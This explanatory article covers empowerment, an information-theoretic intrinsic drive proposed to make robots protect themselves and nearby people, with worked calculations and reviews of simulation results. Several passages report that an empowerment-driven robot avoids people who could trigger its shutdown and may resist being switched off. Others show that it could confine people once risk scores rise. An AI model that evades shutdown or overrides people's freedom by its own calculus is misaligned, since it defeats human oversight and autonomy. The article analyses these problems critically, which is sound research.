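# Robots That Protect People and Themselves Through Intrinsic Drives

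## What an intrinsic drive is and why a robot might need one

An intrinsic drive, or intrinsic motivation, is a source of behaviour that a robot computes from its own relation to its surroundings rather than from a task or reward set by someone else. Researchers have built such drives since the early 1990s, mostly to make machines explore and learn. A smaller group has asked whether such a drive could also lead a robot to protect itself and the people near it without a list of dangers. The best-developed candidate is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can affect what it will later perceive.

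Suppose a warehouse robot has finished its deliveries and has no further instructions. A few metres away, a worker pulling a trolley is walking backwards towards the open edge of a loading dock and has not looked round.

A task is a result that somebody has asked for, and nobody has asked the robot for anything, so it has no task that would make it move. A reward is a number that designers attach to outcomes so that a learning robot comes to prefer some of them. If the designers reward delivered parcels, the robot gets the same score whether or not the worker falls. They will probably also have written explicit safety constraints, which are limits that the robot's behaviour must satisfy whatever its task, such as keeping a metre away from people and never exceeding walking pace. A robot that stands still satisfies both. The one-metre rule might even forbid the robot from helping by rolling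 into the gap between the worker and the edge. The designers could add a rule about dock edges, but it would not cover a floor hatch that somebody leaves open.

A robot with a suitable intrinsic drive would predict, for each move it could make, how much the worker could still do a few seconds later. A worker lying injured below the dock can do very little, while one who has bumped into a robot can still do nearly anything. The robot would choose the move that leaves the worker able to do more. It would not need "edge" or "fall" on a list of hazards, but it would have to recognise the worker, know what the worker can do, and predict reasonably well what a fall does to a person, which is a lot to require.

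### What makes a drive intrinsic

Roboticists took the term "intrinsic motivation" from psychology, where Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define it as doing something for the satisfaction of doing it rather than for a separate result. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warn against reading "intrinsic" as "internal", and use homework to show the difference. A child who does homework to escape punishment is externally motivated. A child who does it in the hope of getting a good job is internally motivated, but not intrinsically, because the homework is still a means to something else. Only a child who does it for enjoyment is intrinsically motivated.

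Oudeyer and Kaplan's own definition, which follows the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, is stricter. An intrinsic drive may compare pieces of information, but it may not depend on what any sensor reading means. A search for surprising situations is therefore intrinsic, but a search for food is not, because hunger works only if the robot treats one particular reading as its energy level. A looser usage requires only that the drive come from the agent's own relation to its world, so it includes bodily needs. The looser usage suits protective robots better because some of their drives start from those needs.

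A drive with no goal in it can still be useful as an internal stand-in for "better off." Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a corkscrew in *Empowerment*. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they rely on such a stand-in rather than comparing the lives they might lead with and without it. Pain works the same way. A burned animal pulls away because of the pain, without calculating its risk of death. Because the animal can judge a new situation by how much it hurts, pain leaves more room for adaptation than a fixed table of stimuli and responses would.

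### Reasons for wanting a general drive

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) argues for giving robots intrinsic drives. Robots that share homes and workplaces with people, such as a warehouse robot, will meet situations that no designer foresaw, where they will have to generate their own goals as well as respond to programmed cues.

Salge and Polani also point to choices that a task leaves open. Two routes to the packing station may take equally long, but on one of them the robot blocks the only door out of an office. Both routes serve the task equally well, so the robot can use a general drive to choose between them.

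Then there is the matter of stopping. The usual protection against a misbehaving robot is a kill switch that halts all its motors, and Salge and Polani object that halting can itself do damage. A robot that has lifted a patient halfway from bed to chair should not go limp. (Whether a robot with a drive to stay operational would accept being switched off is a separate difficulty, and a serious one.)

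These reasons are not equally strong. A drive used only to break ties does not have to be very good, because the robot is choosing among options that already satisfy its task. In unforeseen situations the drive has to be much better, because it alone picks the goal and any flaw in it directly affects what the robot does. The argument about stopping shows that shutdown is a poor universal default, but not that an intrinsic drive should replace it. An engineer could write a specific fallback for the lifting robot, such as lowering the patient slowly, so the drive is useful only where nobody thought to write one.

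### The Three Laws and the word "harm"

Fiction supplied the best-known general rules for robots. In his 1942 story "Runaround", Isaac Asimov set out Three Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so long as doing so breaks neither of the other Laws.

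*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) recounts an Asimov story whose plot turns on a conflict between his Laws of Robotics. A robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool. The Second Law makes it approach and the Third makes it retreat, so it runs in circles until a human enters the same danger and the First Law outweighs the other two. Asimov later argued that the Laws were nothing new, because people want any tool to be safe, do what its user wishes and last.

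Salge and Polani accept the sentiment behind Asimov's laws but doubt that anyone can convey it to a robot in words. A robot told not to "harm" anyone must first work out which facts about a scene bear on harm, a long-standing problem in artificial intelligence. It must also connect the word to something it can sense, and its senses differ radically from a person's. A distance sensor, for example, doesn't register pain. Even if a robot understood language as well as people do, the meaning of "harm" would still be open to dispute. People go to court over what counts as harm, and they have debated the meaning of a few short amendments to the US constitution for decades. The Second Law demands even more, because the robot would have to understand any order a person might give.

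The other problem with Asimov's laws is their loopholes, which appear throughout his stories. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge recalled that robots in one of the books end up putting all the humans into safe containers. Nobody would want to live with robots that obeyed the First Law in this way.

In 2017, Salge and Polani wrote that robots could not turn a directive like "do no harm" into behaviour. That part of the argument is now dated, because robots that run on language models now interpret written rules. But the rules are still ambiguous. Sermanet and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a robot that strictly follows the First Law declines to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient.

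Salge and Polani wanted to keep the intent of the Laws rather than their wording. They looked for quantities that a robot can calculate without language and that would lead it to behave in ways most people recognise as protective. They did not expect to match the exact behaviour that each Law prescribes, and they expressly did not claim to offer a complete ethics for robots. In their approach, safety, compliance and robustness stay secondary to the robot's main mission. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) follows this approach and hypothesises that a robot will avoid harm because it cares about people's future power, but it offers no formal analysis of this.

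Designers must still decide which of a person's senses and actions to include in the calculation, and Salge and Polani acknowledge that this decision affects which human abilities the robot will protect. If the model of a worker includes legs but not fingers, a crushed hand will not change the result.

### Four demands on a drive

Salge and Polani ask four things of any intrinsic drive that is to guide a robot:

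- It does not depend on a task, so it gives the robot a reason to act when nobody has assigned one.
- The robot can compute it from its own perspective, using its own sensor readings and a forward model, which is a prediction of what follows from each action in a given situation. A short-range model is enough, and the robot needs no full picture of the world.
- It applies to many different bodies with little or no retuning, so that nobody has to rewrite the guidelines whenever a robot gets a new gripper.
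- It is sensitive to the body the robot actually has.

A single formula can meet both demands about bodies. It should return different values for a wheeled robot and a legged robot at the top of a staircase, because the stairs give the legged robot more options. Salge and Polani cite simulations in which an agent could pick up and place blocks, and the structures it built came to reflect its body.

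Several drives nearly meet these demands. Curiosity rewards a robot for situations it cannot yet predict well, learning progress rewards it for improving its predictions, and predictive information rewards experience whose past contains a lot of information about its future.

Most such drives aim at knowledge and have no particular tendency to protect anyone. Oudeyer and Kaplan write the simplest novelty reward as a constant multiplied by the robot's prediction error, and one version of learning progress as the error before the robot updates its model minus the error afterwards. Under either formula, if the warehouse robot has never seen anyone fall from a dock, it can expect a large error and plenty to learn, so it has a reason to watch the fall but not to intervene. If it has seen many falls, it gets no reward whether it watches or intervenes. Rewarding predictive information would not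 give it a reason to intervene either, since a robot can find varied but predictable experience with nobody else in the room. These drives may well help an agent survive in the long run, but only indirectly. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, notes that curiosity brings no immediate advantage and helps through the skills it produces.

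Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a way to identify which states are preferable once the agent knows how its actions work locally, not as a way to explore. An agent with high empowerment that knows little about the wider world has no reason to find out more, whereas a curious agent does. They therefore regard the two kinds of drive as complementary. Ranking states is the useful part for protection, because protecting somebody means preferring some of that person's possible situations to others.

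### From actions to perceptions

To quantify influence, Salge and Polani model an agent and its world as a loop of perception and action that runs in time steps. At step t, the agent's sensors give a reading, S(t), which the agent uses to choose an action, A(t). The action changes the rest of the world, R, which then produces the next reading, S(t+1). A fuller version of the model adds a memory, so that earlier readings can also affect the choice. The worker on the dock is in the same kind of loop, with eyes and balance as sensors and muscles as motors.

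The part of the loop from an action to a later reading works as a channel, like a telephone line. An action goes in, a reading comes out, and noise may spoil the match between them. We can therefore measure how much an agent can affect what it perceives by how much information can get through the channel, using mathematics that Claude Shannon published in 1948.

The calculation has to distinguish causation from correlation. If a robot always brakes at red lights, its braking and the red lights are perfectly correlated, but braking does not turn lights red. Salge and colleagues therefore use the readings that would follow if the agent set its action freely, rather than the pattern an observer records.

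Entropy is the first quantity in the calculation. It measures the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it. For an outcome X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. If a second outcome Y is related to X, then learning X usually removes some of the uncertainty about Y. The conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is what remains. The mutual information is what went away:

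I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

This figure depends on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity, C, removes the dependence by taking the best case over all the ways of choosing inputs:

C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x)

For example, imagine a panel with two buttons and a lamp, where the left button always turns the lamp red and the right button always turns it green. If somebody presses each button half the time, the colour is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The button pressed determines the colour, so H(Y|X) is 0 and the capacity is 1 bit.

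Suppose each button now fails one time in ten by producing the other button's colour. Both colours are still equally likely to anyone who cannot see the buttons, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing which button was pressed reduces this to 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits. A ten per cent failure rate therefore removes nearly half the influence, lowering the capacity from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gives the same figure for a disk drive that flips a tenth of its bits.

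If both buttons turn the lamp red, the capacity is 0. It is also 0 if each button fails half the time, because although the lamp keeps changing colour, the colour doesn't depend on which button is pressed. If each button fails every time, the capacity is a full bit again, because each button now reliably produces the other's colour, and anyone who knows this can control the lamp completely.

Because capacity is defined as a maximum, it measures what the available actions make possible, even if the agent is idle or set in its ways. Somebody who presses the left button on the reliable panel nine times out of ten conveys only about 0.47 bits per press, but the panel's capacity is still 1 bit.

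If each action always produces the same result, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Four buttons with four different effects therefore give 2 bits, and if two of the four do the same thing, the capacity falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When the results are noisy, a computer can estimate the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It typically starts by giving every action the same probability, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the average, and stops when the estimate barely changes.

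Empowerment is this capacity, measured from an agent's possible actions to what the agent will perceive one or more steps later. The warehouse robot can compute its own empowerment or, given a model of the worker's body and senses, the worker's. The worker could be in any of dozens of places three seconds from now if standing on the dock, but in very few if lying on the ground below with a broken leg. Empowerment doesn't measure what the outcomes are worth to anybody, though. Two buttons that turn a lamp red or green give 1 bit, and so do two buttons that start and stop a patient's ventilator.

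## Self-preservation: keeping the robot able to act

Robot empowerment measures how much a robot's actions can affect what its own sensors detect. A robot that keeps its empowerment high avoids places where it would get stuck, lose control or break, so Salge and Polani propose this measure as a working substitute for Asimov's Third Law. It is also the easiest form of empowerment to compute, because the robot needs a model of its own body and surroundings but not of anyone else's senses.

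### Scoring a situation

A single action usually reveals little about a situation. If a robot looks only one step ahead, a small room with one free step in every direction gets the same score as an open field. Researchers therefore pick a horizon of n steps and treat every possible sequence of n actions as one input to the channel. The n-step empowerment of a situation r is

E(r) = max I(A;S|r), over all distributions p(a)

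where A is the sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading at the end of it, and I is the mutual information between the two when the robot starts from r. The forward model supplies p(s|r,a), the probability of each reading s after each sequence a.

The usual calculation is "open-loop", meaning that each sequence of actions runs to its end without any reaction to what the sensors pick up on the way. A computer can then treat ten actions in a row as one big action. This simplification leaves out how real robots routinely change course when somebody steps into their path, and Salge and Polani think that robots working with people will need a version that includes such reactions.

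In a simple example, a robot on a grid of squares can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and it senses only which square it is on. If every action works perfectly, its score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings it can produce. One of the places in the table below is a cliff edge with a drop on one side. A robot that goes over the edge breaks and gives the same "dead" reading wherever it lands.

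| Where the robot is | Possible readings after 1 step | Score (bits) | Possible readings after 2 steps | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Cliff edge | 5 | 2.32 | 10 | 3.32 |
| Corridor | 3 | 1.58 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Dead end | 2 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Broken, anywhere | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the corridor, walls block two of the five actions and leave the robot where it is, so only three outcomes are possible. Salge and colleagues reproduce the first map of this kind, which is from 2005 and covers a 10-by-10 maze. Its squares score between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, which means the robot can reach about 11 squares within five steps from the worst positions and 46 from the best.

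A horizon can be too long. With 100 steps, the robot could reach all 100 squares of that maze from any starting square, so every square would score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the robot would have no reason to prefer one to another. The horizon must be long enough to include the hazards that matter but short enough that positions still score differently. Researchers mostly set it by trial and error.

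The choice of sensors matters as much. In another early experiment, which added a box to the grid, squares near the box scored higher when the robot could both push and see it, because the robot could then change the box's position as well as its own. When the robot could push the box but not see it, the box made no difference to the score. When the robot could not move the box, it was an obstacle and lowered the scores around it.

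### From a score to a move

The distribution that achieves the maximum is used only to compute the score, not to choose the robot's actions. On open floor with a one-step horizon, it gives each of the five actions a probability of one fifth, so a robot that followed it would wander at random.

The robot predicts the situation that each available action would lead to next, computes the empowerment of each situation, and takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment. If an action could lead to several situations, the robot averages their empowerment. Researchers call this rule greedy because the robot chooses the best next situation without planning a route to the best situation overall. Salge and Polani give the example of a robot that would like to stand where it could jump off a cliff, because it values having the option. It does not jump, because it would have few or no options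 left at the bottom.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses "potential empowerment" for the maximum, which depends on the situation, and "effective empowerment" for a quantity that also depends on how the agent actually behaves. A robot that turns left at every junction has little effective empowerment there, though its potential empowerment is still high. Below, "empowerment" alone means potential empowerment.

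A robot that moves greedily can get stuck on a small local peak even when a much better position is a few steps away. This happens less often than one might expect in systems that cannot stand still. A swinging pendulum, for instance, has to pass through low-scoring positions and may then arrive near a higher peak.

### Breakdown without a penalty

Designers who train robots by reward often have to choose a penalty for crashing, but an empowerment-driven robot doesn't need one. Once it has broken down, every sequence of actions leads to the same sensor reading. Its empowerment is then the logarithm of one possible outcome, which is zero, the lowest possible score.

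Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tested this in a simulated world of blocks. The agent could walk, climb one block, and pick up or put down earth. A stream of lava divided the world, and any agent next to a lava block died, after which its move commands did nothing. The agent had no instructions to avoid the lava or cross it. In the typical run, it took a block of earth from one step back, placed it over the middle of the stream and walked across within 50 turns. It chose each move greedily, using scores with a 15-step horizon. In another world, where lava spread across open ground, some agents built themselves an island, some dug tunnels, and some stopped the flow with a dam and a trench.

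The result depends on these agents having a perfect model of their world. A robot whose forward model omits lava, or whose horizon ends before the lava arrives, computes a good score until the lava destroys it.

Oddly, the formula also counts fatal outcomes as options. In the table, the cliff edge scores the same as open floor at one step, because lying broken at the bottom is one more distinguishable result. At two steps the edge scores lower, because a robot that has fallen and broken cannot go any further. Similarly, agents in the block world that could not climb still counted the squares at the bottom of a pit as reachable, even though they could never have got out again, but they usually stayed on the surface.

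Noise makes the edge less attractive. If the edge crumbles one time in five and drops the robot whatever it tries to do, different actions can now end in the same fall. This makes the actions harder to tell apart by their outcomes, so the one-step score at the edge falls from 2.32 to about 1.65 bits. Solid ground one square back still scores 2.32, so the robot stays away from the edge. The greedy rule strengthens this effect, because the average score for any action that risks a fall includes some zeros.

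### Computing the score

When results are uncertain, the computer searches for the best distribution with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. For the corridor, the search goes like this:

1. Give all five actions the same probability, 0.2. The robot then ends up where it started with probability 0.6, since three of the actions leave it there, and in each neighbouring square with probability 0.2.
2. For each action, measure how far its results differ from this overall mix. The formula is d(a) = Σ p(s|r,a) log₂ [p(s|r,a)/p(s|r)], summed over the readings s. It gives 0.74 bits for each action that leaves the robot in place and 2.32 bits for each real move.
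3. Average these figures, weighting each by the probability of its action. The first estimate is 1.37 bits.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power of its d, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The real moves rise to one third each and the three others fall to one ninth each.
5. Repeat until the estimate stops changing. Here the second round gives 1.58 bits, the correct answer, and further rounds change nothing.

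With noise, the algorithm needs more rounds, but the steps are the same. The search is worthwhile because giving every action equal probability can understate how much choice the agent has. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Equal probabilities give the agent less than a tenth of a bit, while the maximum is one bit because it can produce two distinct effects.

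The number of possible action sequences quickly becomes a problem. Five actions make 125 sequences over three steps, 3,125 over five and nearly ten million over ten. One method reduces the number by keeping only the short sequences that lead to the most distinct results and building longer ones from those. The agents in the lava world used a cruder shortcut. With 12 actions and a 15-step horizon, they had about 15 quadrillion possible sequences, so they tried 1,000 at random and counted the different places they reached. This works only where the result of each action is certain, and it misses places that are hard to get to. If one sequence in a thousand leads to some place, 1,000 tries will find it about 63 per cent of the time. Salge and colleagues see an advantage in missing such places, because the agent responds more to nearby threats than to distant ones. But the agent may also miss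 an escape route that requires one exact series of moves.

Real robots bring another problem because their motor forces and joint angles vary continuously. Without noise, a continuous action could carry unlimited information and every score would be infinite. Sorting the values into bins avoids this but can create false differences. If a robot moves in steps of 0.2 metres and the computer rounds its position to the nearest metre, it seems to have more influence at 1.5 metres than at 1 metre, because a single step from 1.5 metres can change the rounded figure.

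Jung and colleagues use sampling instead. For each sequence, they draw 200 possible end states from the forward model, then calculate how likely every other sequence was to produce those states. The method can handle complicated dynamics, but somebody has to specify the noise. With too little noise, every situation gets the top score, and with too much, they all look alike. They found workable levels by trial and error. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of sequences, so 125 sequences need about three million per round and 3,125 need about two billion. Salge and colleagues wrote in their introduction to empowerment that these calculations had to run offline, which ruled the method out for robots at the time.

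A much faster approximation treats the world as a linear channel with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise: the reading is a matrix times the action, plus noise. A standard piece of matrix algebra splits such a channel into independent ones, and the capacity is

C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ)

where gᵢ says how strongly the i-th channel comes through above its noise and Pᵢ is the power that goes into it. The computer shares out a fixed total power, starting with the strongest channel and moving on to others when the returns diminish, a procedure that engineers call water-filling. The price is an assumption that doubling an action doubles its effect, at least near the current situation. This blurs exactly the sudden changes, such as reaching an object that the robot can move, that the exact calculation picks out well.

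The total power is another setting, and changing it can reverse the robot's preferences. Suppose one situation has a single channel of gain 10 and another has two channels of gain 3 each. With a total power of 0.1, the first scores 0.50 bits and the second 0.20. With a total power of 10, the first scores 3.33 bits and the second 4.00. Salge and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal in a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, it swung up and balanced, but with a strong one, it stayed hanging at the bottom under some settings. Fitting a stronger motor to an otherwise identical robot could therefore change where the robot prefers to be.

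More recent methods learn the estimate with neural networks. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, replaced the brute-force averaging over actions with a fast approximation for continuous environments, and *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) extended the approach to unknown dynamics. In a typical variational method, one network proposes actions and another, q, looks at the start and the end and guesses which actions came between. The better it guesses, the more information the actions must have left behind:

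I(A;S|r) ≥ H(A|r) + E[log₂ q(a|r,s)]

The right-hand side can never exceed the true information, but it can fall well short if the guessing network is poor or has had too little training data. The computer no longer has to list the sequences, but training data must be collected. *Scaling Empowered Agents* notes that a later method, which learns a compressed forward model, similarly depends on having tried enough action sequences in the high-scoring regions.

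### What the experiments found

The best-known results come from Jung and colleagues, who controlled three simulated machines using empowerment alone. The first was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. With a three-step horizon, the controller rocked the pendulum back and forth until it had enough energy, raised it upright and kept it there. They then computed the best possible behaviour for the explicit goal of getting upright as fast as possible, and the empowerment controller's behaviour was nearly the same. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* also reports a reliable swing-up, using a learned estimate of empowerment and no given model of the pendulum.

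The second machine was a bicycle moving at constant speed. It counted as fallen once it leaned more than 12 degrees, and after that nothing the rider did had any effect, so the score was zero. Jung and colleagues started it at leans of up to 10 degrees either way and tipping at up to 30 degrees a second, and it stayed up for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of these starts. In many of the failed runs, no action could have prevented the fall, such as when the bicycle started out leaning hard to the left and tipping further left. One failure came from sampling error and went away with more samples.

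The third was a two-part gymnast that hangs from a bar and can bend only at the hips. It swung up into a handstand and held it with the help of a "balance" action, which Jung and colleagues took from a controller they had designed for the handstand. That action worked only very near the handstand, so the gymnast still relied on empowerment to get there.

In all three problems, staying able to act also achieves what the designer wants. The most controllable position for a bicycle, for example, is also the desired one. With a robot arm, the two goals can conflict. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimated empowerment from recordings of simulated robots, and found the expected peaks at maze junctions and low values in corners and dead ends. But when an arm picked up a block, its empowerment rose as the gripper closed and then fell while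 the arm carried the block, because the gripper had to stay shut. An arm that followed only this estimate would have an incentive to put the block down.

Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel looked at a conflict between the drive and a task in 2019. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, trained networks to turn camera-style images and action sequences into a form in which the linear Gaussian formula applies, so that they could estimate empowerment quickly without knowing the dynamics. They then placed a ball-shaped agent in a 20-by-20 box with a thick wall across it. Two tunnels led through the wall to the side with the goal, a narrow one in the middle and a roomier one farther from the goal. The agent learned from the reward

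R = (1 at the goal, otherwise 0) + β × empowerment

and as Zhao and colleagues raised β, it came to prefer the longer way round. They describe this route as safer. In their simulation, though, the narrow tunnel could not hurt the agent. It bumped into walls more often there and had fewer places to go within its five-step horizon, which is what a low empowerment score already means. The experiment shows that designers can trade speed for room to manoeuvre by turning one dial, but it did not measure whether the agent had fewer accidents.

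The main evidence from a physical robot is older. In *CORBYS Cognitive Control Architecture for Robotic Follower*, Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013) built a robot that follows a person. Salge and Polani describe how it behaved. Programmers hand-coded the robot to follow the person, but it also learned how its surroundings responded to its actions, computed an empowerment map of the room, and used the map to adjust its route. It kept clear of walls and obstacles, and it would not enter a narrow passage between it and the person because the passage would have restricted its movement.

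Staying out of the passage was sensible self-protection, but it meant the robot followed poorly. This was a single demonstration, and Salge and Polani mention no comparison with a robot that simply keeps a fixed distance from walls, which would probably have stayed out too. Earlier work on physical robots had hardly gone beyond a robot dog that moved its head to learn how its actions changed its camera image. A limited search found no tests of robot empowerment on physical robots from 2025 or 2026, and the published results for the new estimators described above come from simulation.

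### Why the drive keeps a robot away from people

The follower robot's map did not account for what the person might do. Salge and Polani added the person's possible actions in a simplified simulation of the same kind of setting. Their robot had a common safety feature that shut it down whenever a person was within a set distance. The robot used 2,000 random paths to predict where the person might be three steps later, then computed its own empowerment at each point in the room.

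The robot's empowerment dropped sharply near the person. It was zero inside the shutdown distance, where the robot could not act, and low just outside it, where the person might step closer and switch the robot off. A robot that seeks higher empowerment therefore stays away from people. This matters a great deal for off switches, because the robot has a reason to avoid anyone who could stop it.

A person who cannot stop the robot still lowers its score by being hard to predict. Suppose the grid robot is back on open floor, and a person on the square to its east is equally likely to stay or step aside. Moving east now works half the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, so its one-step score drops from 2.32 to 2.09 bits. If the robot could tell what the person was about to do, it would score 2.32 when the square was about to be free and 2.00 when it was not, an average of 2.16.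 The person therefore lowers the robot's score by an average of 0.16 bits by taking up space, and by a further 0.07 bits by being unpredictable.

Salge and Polani found the same thing on a larger scale when they gave their robot a better model of the person. In the second version, the robot correctly expected the person to walk towards one corner of the room. The dangerous zone shifted in that direction, and the boundary between good and bad positions became sharper. The robot could now keep a high score much closer to the person, as long as it stayed on the side the person was walking away from. The room and the drive were the same in both versions. In a related study, a game companion that fled from its player also became less timid when its designers had it assume that the player meant well.

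Learning such a model on the job is awkward because the formula does not distinguish between a person who is erratic and one whom the robot has not yet learned to predict. Both make the results of the robot's actions uncertain, so an untrained robot will tend to avoid the people it needs to watch. Salge and Polani suggest that such robots may need something like the socialisation of young animals, with early experience arranged so that they learn how others behave. Jung and colleagues had their pendulum controller seek out uncertainty while it was learning its own model, by raising the score of any action whose result was uncertain. This is harmless with a pendulum, but near people it would reward a robot for trying the actions whose results it could least predict.

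With a better model, the robot has fewer reasons to keep away from people but still no reason to approach them. Salge and Polani note that a person who repairs or recharges the robot would raise its empowerment and so attract it, if the benefit arrives within the horizon. The horizons in these experiments are only a few steps long, but a battery lasts for hours. In the warehouse, a robot with only this drive would have no reason to help the worker backing towards the edge of the dock, and it would probably roll away if it could not predict the worker's next step.

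## Protecting the human: keeping the person able to act

A robot that considers only its own empowerment has no reason to help the worker on the loading dock. Salge and Polani therefore propose a drive based on human empowerment, which is the channel capacity from the person's actions to the person's senses. The robot chooses its own actions to increase the person's empowerment. Salge and Polani intend this drive as a working substitute for Asimov's First Law.

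In a situation r, the person's score is

E_h(r) = max I(A_h;S_h|r), over all distributions p(a_h)

where A_h is a sequence of the person's actions and S_h is what the person's senses pick up at the end of it. The robot's motors and sensors do not appear in the formula. The robot is just part of the person's surroundings, like a wall that happens to be able to move. It picks its moves by the greedy rule, using the person's score instead of its own.

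Suppose the worker is on the grid from the earlier examples, with one free square of floor between the worker and the drop behind. In two steps the worker can reach 12 squares or go over the edge, which makes 13 outcomes, or 3.70 bits. If the robot rolls onto the free square, the worker can no longer reach that square or fall, and the remaining 11 outcomes give 3.46 bits. A robot that expects the worker to stand still will therefore leave that square open.

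If the robot expects the worker to take another step back, it moves in to block the step. The worker would otherwise end up on the last square of floor, where the score is 3.32 bits. With the robot in the way, the worker stays put and keeps 3.46 bits. If the robot expects two steps back, the worker's score would be zero without the block, compared with 3.46 bits with it.

So the robot needs both a model of everything the worker could do, which it uses to compute the score, and a prediction of what the worker will do next, which determines the situation it scores. Without a good prediction, it may count the fall as another option to preserve.

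### The laser simulation

Salge and Polani illustrated the drive with a simulated room in which a laser beam stops a person from crossing. The beam does nothing to the robot, and the robot's body can block it. They computed the person's empowerment for every place the robot might stand.

The person's score was highest when the robot stood in the beam near the right-hand wall, because the person could then walk past. A robot that follows the scores would go there without any instruction about lasers. The score was low when the robot stood right beside the person, because it was in the way. When the robot was far from both the person and the beam, its exact position did not affect the score.

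A count on the grid gives the same pattern. In the table below, the beam acts as a wall, the person can take two steps, and the robot stays still.

| Beam | Robot | Squares the person can reach | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly in front of the person | Far away | 9 | 3.17 |
| Directly in front of the person | Blocking the beam at its source | 13 | 3.70 |
| Directly in front of the person | Directly behind the person | 7 | 2.81 |
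| Three steps away | Far away | 13 | 3.70 |
| Three steps away | Blocking the beam at its source | 13 | 3.70 |

The robot gives the person four more squares by blocking the beam, but only if the person is close enough to use them. If the person would need two steps to cross the beam, blocking it adds only one square, and if the person would need three, it adds none. Salge and Polani also found in their simulation that the robot had a clear reason to block the laser only when the person was near it.

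The simulated laser stops people rather than hurting them, so blocking it is more like opening a door than preventing an injury. Blocking a dangerous beam would also raise the score. If crossing the beam left the person injured and unable to move, "injured" would be a tenth outcome in the first row, for a total of 3.32 bits, compared with 3.70 when the beam is blocked.

The designers of a computer game tested the same drive in a companion character. The companion kept off the squares next to the player, where it would have been in the way. When it predicted that enemies were about to shoot the player dead, it tried to kill them first.

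### What the robot has to know about the person

Human empowerment requires the robot to identify the person in the scene and know what that person can do and perceive. Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is difficult, but argue that it is worthwhile because even a rough model of human bodies and senses would work in many situations, while a rule about dock edges works only there.

*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes four doors that a robot can open for a person. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so opening B and C lets the person reach every place they could reach with all four open. A robot that did not account for the person's size would count A as a way out, and in a fire it might open A first.

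The choice of senses matters even more. In the laser simulation, the modelled person could sense only their own position, so the drive protected only their freedom to move. A robot with this model could sound a deafening alarm next to somebody's ear without lowering the score. To protect hearing, the designers would have to let the modelled person perceive sounds and affect them. Each addition slows the calculation.

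The drive protects people against disabling injuries much better than against painful ones. A burn on the forearm that leaves the person able to walk and grip does not reduce their options, so the score does not change. Adding a pain sense to the model does not solve this, because the formula counts how many different readings a person can bring about, whether or not they are unpleasant. Constant pain is a constant reading, so it does not affect the score either.

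### Slow harm and short horizons

A robot that looks only a few seconds ahead has a reason to stop a fall or a bullet. But if a heater in the warehouse is leaking carbon monoxide, the worker can still walk anywhere in those few seconds, so the robot has no reason to act until the worker is close to collapse.

A short horizon can also make the robot oppose things that are good for people. A plaster cast limits what somebody can do today so that they can do more in three months. A robot with a one-hour horizon would count only the loss and might help remove the cast. Salge and Polani compare this with environmental laws, which limit what people may do now to prevent damage later. They conclude that the drive in its present form is suited to preventing harms with immediate consequences, such as a robot getting in somebody's way.

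The formula allows a longer horizon, but using one would slow the calculation and could make the scores more alike, as it does for robot empowerment. The robot would also have to predict how gas or a healing bone affects a human body over hours or weeks. Salge and Polani suggest working at longer timescales and several levels of detail, but did not build such a system.

### Would the robot lock people up for their own safety?

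A robot driven to preserve people's empowerment would avoid confining them, because confinement would reduce it. Salge makes this point in The Conversation's *Asimov's laws won't stop robots harming humans*, using the example of the film *I, Robot*, in which robots confine people to keep them from harm. Opening a locked door for somebody raises their empowerment, restraining them lowers it for a while, and a serious injury may reduce it to zero. The robot would therefore not normally push people, but it could push somebody out of the way of a falling object. In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), Salge adds that nobody wants to be "oppressively protected by robots to minimize any chance of harm".

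The reply is right that preserving options is different from minimising every risk, but a robot with this drive will still restrict people when the formula rates the danger as large enough. Suppose somebody can reach 1,000 places, which gives a score of 9.97 bits. Closing off half of them lowers the score by one bit. A 10 per cent risk of death lowers the expected score by about the same amount, because death brings the score to zero. The robot would therefore close off half the places to remove any risk of death greater than about 10 per cent. To remove a 1 per cent risk, it would close off up to about 67 places.

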